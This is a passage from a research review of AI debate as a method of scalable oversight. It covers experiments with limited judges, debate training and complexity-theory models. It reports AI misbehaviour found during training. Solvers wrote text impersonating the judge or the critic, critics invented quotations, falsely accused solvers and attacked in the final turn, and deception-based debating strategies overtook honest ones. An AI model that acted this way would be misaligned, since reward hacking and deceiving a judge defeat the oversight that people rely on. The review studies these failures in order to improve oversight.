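Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the story hidden and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The same order held for consultancy. Arguments in the debaters' own words helped the side with the wrong answer, and without quotations that side could invent a different story. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read. However, 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly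 on the quotations.

A judge who has read the story hardly needs the debate. On three tasks with a hidden article, one of them QuALITY, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat an AI judge who had neither article nor debate, but did not beat one who read the article. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, giving GPT-4-Turbo the text raised its accuracy by about 44 points, while debate without the text raised it by 28. A judge with the whole text has everything the debaters could quote and more, so this comparison can't show how debate works. It does show that the judge mainly lacked knowledge of the story. With the text and no one to explain it, GPT-4-Turbo answered more than nine in ten questions correctly, so it could already do nearly all the reasoning they required.

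The most direct evidence on replies comes from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to debate QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained for the task. To separate the effects of debate's features, they started with consultancy and added those features in steps.

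| What the judge works from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68 |
| Two consultants judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72 |
| Two consultants read side by side, neither having seen the other | 75 |
| Debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77 |

Hearing from both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate. The chance to reply accounts for at most two, and those may come from the debaters' different training instead. In a separate test, the judge was as accurate after debates with one speech per side, which allow no replies, as after debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation played little part in the judge's decisions. They can't tell whether the judge ignored good replies or the debaters failed to write any, and using an 8-billion-parameter model makes this a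 weak test of rebuttal.

### Why it matters who does the quoting

Judges did worse with human consultants than with human debaters, even though the consultants revealed more of the story on average (5.8%, compared with 3.5%). In Khan and colleagues' experiment, quotations from a single consultant raised the AI judge's accuracy only from 48% to 54%. Extra text doesn't help a judge if the consultant chose it to hide the decisive line, whereas in a debate, an opponent who wants the judge to see that line will quote it.

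Michael and colleagues go further and suggest that competition makes even claims with no supporting quotation more credible. In the alien ship example, a debater can't use a quotation to prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But a judge who has never seen the story can reason that the other side would have quoted such a mention if it existed. The judge can't make this inference with a lone consultant, whose word on the same point is very weak evidence. The inference may not need much argument, though, because the missing line would be just as noticeable if the two sides only presented quotations.

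Competition also changes what debaters learn. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to debate, it came to quote 96% more words, and its judge became four points more accurate. The model they trained as a consultant came to quote about 70% less, although that trend was barely significant, and it repeated itself more. Its judge did not improve. So an adversary may be valuable in training even if its replies do little to help the judge.

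This supports a modified form of the retrieval reading, in which the judge is helped by evidence that two opposed parties have selected and by a source that neither can fake. Khan and colleagues explicitly accept the need for such a source. They expect debate to fail without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could make up a consistent alternative story and the judge couldn't detect it. The case remains incomplete for human judges, since neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues report a test in which people judged from the debaters' quotations alone.

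### Later work on the same stories

The finding that better debaters produce better verdicts has held up, on modest evidence. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, gave Qwen 2.5 models written debating strategies and let the strategies compete over 20 generations, keeping the winners and varying them. The judge never saw the story. In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure covers all seven families of strategy, including one that the researchers deliberately kept bad, so part of the correlation reflects only that very weak debaters don't help a judge. A run with 100 questions gives some further reason for caution, because strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations.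 *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of debaters and judges more widely and likewise reports that accuracy on QuALITY may improve with better models.

Recent papers have criticized the design of these experiments more than their results. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that most of the positive results for debate come from experiments that hide reference material from the judge, which they call a poor stand-in for a difference in ability. A judge who has every relevant fact can still fall for a false argument that is too sophisticated to see through. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore shows the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters have no hidden source to reveal.

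Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge because they expected future systems to know far more than the people who supervise them. A judge with no access to the text is in roughly the same position as those supervisors. The analogy works best for knowledge that a system can quote from a source the judge trusts. They doubt that it extends to knowledge built up from very many examples, such as an expert's intuition, which a debater may be unable to put into a few checkable lines.

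## Debates in which nothing is hidden from the judge

When the judge can't read the story, debaters help largely by quoting it. If debate also helps with limited reasoning, judges should do better with debate than without it, even when they see exactly what the debaters see.

Early evidence that debate helps in this setting was weak. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters did well when the judge couldn't see the story, also ran a few debates on questions with no hidden text. The judge did no better than when it answered alone. But the judge was the same model as the debaters, so the result can't show whether stronger debaters would help a weaker judge.

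### Nine tasks, three with a hidden article

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a much broader test with nine tasks, each made up of 128 questions with two possible answers. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These covered exam questions, school arithmetic, formal logic, common misconceptions, graduate science, and college questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote all the arguments, and four models judged the text tasks.

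| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

With nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. Debate made no clear difference on the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to benefit from their arguments. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but consultancy is again easy to beat.

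The closest thing to a matched comparison uses GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In one version, the debaters could read and quote an expert's explanation of the right answer, which the judge could not see. In the other, nobody had the explanation. The judge began with the same question and the same kind of choice in both versions, and only the debaters' knowledge changed. GPQA contributed to both columns of the table, and the overall pattern is what one would expect if debaters can pass on knowledge they have but can't make up for knowledge they lack. This is only suggestive, because the significance tests pool all the tasks of each type. An expert's explanation also contains both facts and reasoning, so even a large difference between the two versions would not show which the judge had needed.

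The logic task, PrOntoQA, is a purer test of reasoning. Each question gives the judge all the facts and rules, which are made up, and the judge must choose between a valid chain of reasoning and one that reverses some of the statements. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The researchers picked only failures, so the 12 debates don't show how often the judge chooses correctly after a flaw is pointed out. The causes of failure do seem to vary by task. Of 12 failures on questions about common misconceptions, six came from ambiguous wording and only one from the judge's logic.

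When Kenton and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before choosing, accuracy either fell or showed no clear change. The researchers suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

When the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself on the text tasks with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges who heard only this side were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because right answers were far more common, the strongest judge was about as accurate overall with debate as without it, and weaker judges did worse with debate. Someone mainly worried about accepting wrong answers might still prefer debate.

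### Code and grid puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found larger gains from debate with newer models. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic, which is the same model, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

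The puzzles come from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each one shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. This requires almost no prior knowledge, so a judge who misses a wrong answer is almost certainly limited by reasoning. On the programming problems, missing knowledge can also cause failure, since a judge may not know a standard algorithm.

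Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of a judge's F1 score for identifying correct solutions and its F1 score for identifying wrong ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly on this measure even if most solutions are correct.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems debater solves alone (%) | Problems judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
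| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

The two changes near zero could easily be due to chance. The 14-point gain on code depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which is the safer figure for that pairing.

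Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is because a critic can point to a specific failure, such as a grid that the proposed rule doesn't fit or an input on which the program gives the wrong output. A judge has to consider every possible input to establish that a program is right, but only has to trace one to confirm that it fails there. The critic therefore shortens the judge's reasoning without adding any fact about the problem. The test for telling the two causes apart would count a correct verdict after this kind of help as evidence of limited reasoning.

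According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if two conditions hold. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. Every model was better at checking solutions than at solving problems, but that wasn't enough. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly assessed 76% to 91% of solutions. But in the two pairings that gained nothing from debate, the critic assessed solutions only about as well as the judge did alone.

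The judge must also check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. With a critic, judges in the three pairings that gained had done so in 91% to 100% of verdicts. The gpt-oss judge's rate was 67% to 82% without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. With a critic, these two judges mostly summarised the disagreement. People who read an AI's explanation similarly tend to do less checking of their own.

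One critique did as well as a full debate. In the pairings that gained from debate, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who also read rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Once the judge has checked an objection such as a failing input, more argument rarely changes the verdict. A second independent consultant did not close the gap on the code problems, so extra text from the same side was not a substitute for a critique. Arnesen and colleagues had also found that replies added little when the judge could not see the story, but in that setting the useful part of an opening statement was probably the quotation.

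Judges who saw a critique scored within three points of the critic, so anyone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict instead. A judge is useful only if the critic might be wrong or dishonest, and nothing in this experiment rewarded dishonesty. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same experiments, objected that the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and not like adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The results are good evidence that an honest, more capable critic can help a judge with limited reasoning, but they don't show what happens when the critic is adversarial.

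Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish their two conditions as a general rule. In every pairing, the conditions also either both held or both failed, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. Both grid pairings gained and two of the three code pairings did not, so the task or the models' general ability may explain part of the difference.

### Unfamiliar science

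A judge can still lack knowledge of the topic when no text is hidden. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. A judge chose one statement from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

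The study included 507 people in five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is real but less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the participants in each condition to hold a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain how a group could start below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, roughly half the actual gain. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. The two groups' final scores differ by only about nine points, which could easily be due to chance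 with groups of this size.

People who were confident after a debate were right more often. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Combining separate verdicts from small groups by majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not add to accuracy.

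These judges had a knowledge gap even though nobody had withheld a document from them. One pair of statements, for example, concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. A person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe that the policy dealt only with exploratory research. A fact about aviation history would correct the mistake, and the debaters knew it from their training but the judge did not. The design resembles a hidden-information experiment, except that the hidden source is the debaters' memory. It is also harder on the judge, who has no verified quotations and must decide which of two confident accounts to believe. So even when no text is hidden from the judge, we can't conclude from that alone that a debate helped anyone to reason.

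The AI judges were in a different position because they already knew most of the answers:

| AI judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are clearly more than chance. A judge who is right 85% of the time before a debate has much more room to get worse than to improve, so the contrast with people is not evidence that people follow arguments better. Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing AI judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. These figures are hard to compare with those for people who are sincerely mistaken, because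 a model told to hold a belief may be following its instructions more than failing to see the truth.

### Advisers who try to agree

Jiang and colleagues think debate is too demanding for a weak judge, and propose that the AIs settle the disagreement themselves. In their method, disagreement resolution, two AI consultants begin with different answers. At each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

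Jiang and colleagues tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions, keeping only the 620 that exactly one consultant answered correctly at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma model. The table shows their accuracy averaged over three sets of questions.

| What the judge reads | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (%) | Both pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
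| Question only | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| No judge: first answer of the stronger consultant | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

With debate, these judges were about as accurate as if they had picked one of the two consultants by coin toss, and less accurate than if the consultants had never replied to each other. For a judge this weak, hearing both sides of an expert dispute evidently does not make up for being unable to assess it.

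Disagreement resolution did better on average, but mostly because the consultants effectively made the decision instead of the judge. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Always using the first answer from the stronger consultant in each pair, Claude or Kimi, would have scored even higher on average. Only the pair of GLM and Kimi did better than its stronger member, which is the best evidence that the discussion itself led to some correct answers.

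The method also depends on honest consultants, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The judges were wrong on 38% of the questions, nearly always because the consultants had agreed on a wrong answer. A judge has even less reason to object when two consultants agree than when there is only one, so two dishonest or mistaken consultants could be very persuasive. The method also lost its advantage over debate when Jiang and colleagues tried more capable judges with GPT-4o and Claude, and debate came out about three points ahead.

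### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models. Debates between models that are already trained can't show what happens when a model has thousands of attempts to learn what persuades its judge. In 2026, researchers began to test this on mathematics, where the judge sees the whole problem and the final answers can be checked against a key.

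Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes gave 0.75. In debate training, the solver model also learned to act as a critic, which wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's reward, or 0.25 in this example.

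Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. The two-point difference at the peak is small. Staying near the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and when to stop training.

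This is weaker evidence about reasoning limits than it first appears, because the solver trained without a critic had learned to write passages impersonating the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. A judge who falls for them needs protection from a trick more than help with a long inference. Debate training produced no such passages, and Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking it prevented or why.

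In another experiment, which bears more directly on reasoning, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems alone. This judge benefited from a critique, and benefited more when the solver could reply to it. The solver's reply had made no difference with the standard judge. More rounds may therefore help when the judge can do very little of the reasoning, which would qualify Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is enough. In these debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the solver replied in capital letters.

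Critics in these experiments learned to mislead whenever doing so increased their reward. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Having the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, to help the judge without a critic, lowered peak accuracy and led to worse hacking.

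Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, found a more severe problem with the critic. They trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics with a small Llama model as judge. The solver became more accurate, and its final accuracy was between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. But the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that a solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

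Wells and colleagues blame the critic's reward and the fact that it spoke last. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment also spoke last and did much less damage. Kenton and colleagues' word limits, harder problems and more capable models may account for the difference. Wells and colleagues' results also come from a single training run for each method, whereas Kenton and colleagues pooled four runs with debate and three without.

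It is not yet clear how much the critic's own training contributes. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training with less compute by generating many arguments and keeping the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In their own preliminary trials, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

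Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly stating whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or because the critic's arguments too rarely changed them. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the difficulty resembles the one in the logic debates of 2024, where a debater had often found the flaw but the judge could not use it.

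## Mathematical models of a limited judge

When a real judge gives a wrong verdict, researchers have to work out from the transcript whether the judge lacked a fact or couldn't follow the argument. In a mathematical model, they don't have to infer this, because whoever builds the model decides exactly what the judge can do. The judge is an algorithm with separate limits on how many steps of computation it can carry out and how much information it can get from the question or an outside source. A wrong verdict is due to limited computation if the judge could have reached the right one from the information it already had, given unlimited time, and to missing information if it couldn't.

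### Problems a weak judge can settle

Complexity theory measures computation by how fast the work grows with the length of the question, *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For a question 100 symbols long, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer finishes at once, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough boundary of what is practical. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.

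Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, modelled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and asked which harder questions it could settle with help from powerful AIs it doesn't trust.

A single advocate can help a good deal. Suppose a school wants to know whether it can fit 300 exams into ten sessions so that no pupil has two at once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that answers every question of this kind. But if such a timetable exists, an advocate can produce it, and the judge only has to check it for clashes. If none exists, nothing the advocate produces will pass. The class NP consists of questions like this one, where every "yes" has a short proof that a judge can check in polynomial time. A lone advocate is safe here because the judge can check the whole proof, which is seldom possible in consultancy. A "no" is harder to establish, since showing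 that one timetable fails doesn't prove that they all do.

Adding a second debater lets the judge decide harder questions. If two debaters, Alice and Bob, each make one statement, Alice wins if she can find a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. In longer debates, as in a board game, a good move is one that wins against every defence. The class PSPACE contains all the questions that an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists already knew that every such question can be turned into a game with polynomially many moves, whose winner a polynomial-time judge can determine at the end.

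| Who speaks to the judge | When the answer is "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge works it out alone | P |
| One advocate | Some proof passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | Some statement survives every reply | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Two debaters, with more statements for longer questions | Alice has a winning strategy | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues conclude that a suitable polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by watching a debate, if both sides play optimally. They compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

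The theorem addresses a limit on reasoning alone, since the judge can see the whole question and lacks only the time to work through it. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper presents it as an analogy for human debate, not a prediction.

An everyday example in the same paper involves missing knowledge as well as limited reasoning. Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller didn't know about the expedited service until Bob mentioned it. The judge in the theorem can verify the final statement for itself, but the traveller has to look up the passport service or take Bob's word for it.

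### Six pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the judge had limited information. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from only four or six of its pixels. A search algorithm played both debaters and saw the whole image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

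| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels (%) | Debate, liar can change the claim (%) | Debate, liar commits to one digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the judge chose among ten digits when the pixels were random, and only between the two claimed digits when the liar had committed to one. To succeed against a committed liar, the honest side had to beat all nine possible lies, though it could choose different pixels against each. The middle column is a closer comparison with random pixels, because any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar. In that column, debate added about 12 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

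Most of the remaining successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not show that a 5 lacks the strokes that would make it an 8. More generally, a judge who sees only what the debaters can show may never learn what is absent.

The researchers acknowledged that they used an advantage in knowledge in place of an advantage in reasoning because they lacked AIs that could out-reason a person in conversation. Later experiments with hidden stories made the same substitution. Carro and colleagues, following Kenton and colleagues, argue that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally span several abilities, including factual knowledge, logical reasoning and creativity.

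*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalizes the pixel game into a model of a judge who lacks information. The world consists of many separate features, which the debaters take turns revealing. The judge reasons perfectly from what it has seen but can consider only a fixed number of features. It can verify just one of them, which is enough to deter lies because an opponent would direct the judge to any false one. If each debater can reveal *N* features and the answer depends on at most *N*, the true answer wins because an honest debater can reveal every relevant feature without the opponent's help.

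If a debate has too few turns, the judge may learn nothing about the answer. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 11 coins landed heads, and each debater can reveal five. After seeing ten coins, even a judge with unlimited computing power has a 50% chance of being right.

### A dispute over 1,024 payments

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how debate shortens a computation. The same method works for a simple sum. Suppose a judge has the bank records for 1,024 payments from a company's account but no time to add them up. Alice says the payments come to £500,100, and Bob says this is wrong. The true total is £500,000.

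1. Alice must state the total for each half of the list. She says £240,100 for payments 1 to 512 and £260,000 for the rest. The judge checks that the two figures add up to £500,100.
2. Since they do, at least one of them must be false if the overall total is false. Bob, who has added up the payments, points to the first half.
3. Alice splits that half into two quarters, the judge checks the addition, and Bob again chooses the part he says is wrong.
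4. Each round halves the disputed range, from 1,024 payments to 512, then 256, and so on. After ten rounds, only payment 389 is left. Alice says that it was £150.
5. The judge looks it up in the bank records and finds £50. Bob wins.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one payment, whereas adding the whole list would have taken 1,023 additions. With a million payments, the judge would need only about 20 rounds. Alice can split her £100 error between the halves, but she can't remove it, because the halves must add up to her earlier claim. If her original total is true, she can give true figures throughout, and whichever payment Bob finally disputes will match the record.

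Now suppose someone made payment 389 in cash and kept no receipt. Both debaters know the amount, but the judge doesn't. Alice says £150 and Bob says £50. The ten rounds run as before, and every addition is correct, but at the last step the judge can't tell which amount is right. If the judge finds the two equally plausible, the verdict is a guess, and more rounds can't improve it. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin flip, where debating the result is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

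If the judge is missing even one of the 1,024 records, the guarantee no longer holds, because Alice can place her whole lie in the payment that the judge can't check. The debate still makes the judge's knowledge gap easier to close, since a trusted bookkeeper would only have to answer a question about one payment instead of auditing the whole account.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Later models deal with missing facts by giving the judge an oracle, a source that answers any basic question in a single step without revealing how it reached the answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the oracle to represent human judgement, search results, camera observations and any other outside source the AI consults. In the payments example, looking up a bank record is a query to the oracle.

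In this model, a specialist's opinion and a fact from a database therefore each count as one query. The main question is how few queries the judge can manage with, since only the judge's queries take up real people's time. The debaters can also query the oracle, but their queries represent an AI predicting from its training what a person would say.

The oracle is also why these researchers use two debaters. In the early 1990s, theorists proved that a polynomial-time judge can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted advocate. The proof turns each step of the computation into algebra, which is impossible when some steps are a person's opinions and nobody can write down how the person forms them. With an arbitrary oracle, the theorem is false, but the corresponding theorem for debate remains true.

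The 2018 version of debate required an honest debater with unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side does little more work than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the payments, Alice would write out all the running totals and Bob would point to the first bad one. The number of queries to the oracle stays constant however long the computation is.

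People don't all give the same answer to a question, so a further version lets the oracle answer "yes" with some probability. Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study, predicting that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods, and Bob objects. The judge asks a group of raters only whether the study's methods have a clear flaw. If close to three quarters say yes, Alice wins.

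The number of raters depends on how sensitive the final answer is to changes in the human answers. A constant, *K*, measures this sensitivity. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The number of queries grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task. Even at *K* = 1, the figures in the published protocol would require about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. The result describes how the number of queries grows, and nobody could run this version as written.

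Two assumptions limit what doubly-efficient debate can do for a real judge. First, Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, even though the judge will read only one of them. Second, the oracle's answers must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that in such models, human judgements define what is correct. A judge who has never heard of a drug interaction would still fail, since the oracle representing that judge would approve the prescription.

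### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much a judge must inspect. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

In this model, the computation is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, Alice's value for that gate, and the two values that feed into it. For a circuit with about a million gates, Bob's number takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so 23 bits are enough. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

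The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on the ones before it, can reach only about a million positions across all possible debates. If the question is longer than that and the answer depends on every bit, some relevant bit would never affect the verdict. The judge must therefore read at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the question's length.

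The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. A judge can decide a question by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length exactly when the question belongs to PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE, except that the judge may also use a short piece of advice that depends only on the question's length.

This is the theory's strongest support for debate as a remedy for limited reasoning. But the count leaves out the length of the debate and the work of the debaters, whom the model assumes to be all-powerful. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort, because most of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, and a real judge may need hours of study to understand what is there. If one of the last three bits is a fact that the judge can't obtain, the other 22 can't replace it.

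### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these methods rely on Bob to locate the error. In the payments example he can, because he has added up the payments himself. When the computation is harder, he may not be able to locate the error even if he is certain there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It arose unplanned when people debated physics questions, so it isn't only a theoretical worry.

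*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from number theory. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about some interval, but not which one. If he guesses between two halves of the remaining range in each round, with an even chance of being right, he has about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

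Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she doesn't need to, because under the earlier rules Bob loses if he can't find it. An honest Alice who gives a long, correct argument may look much the same to the judge, since any step the judge examines will almost certainly be sound in both cases.

The debate fails here because of a limit on the debaters, which no change to the judge would fix. The judge has no knowledge gap or reasoning limit of the usual kind, since it could confirm a factor with one division if anyone named one. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem only by requiring Alice to write out a complete argument that people could check, and many true claims have no such argument of a manageable length.

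### Making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate shifts the task of finding the error from Bob to Alice. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of picking the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. A human judges the final round.

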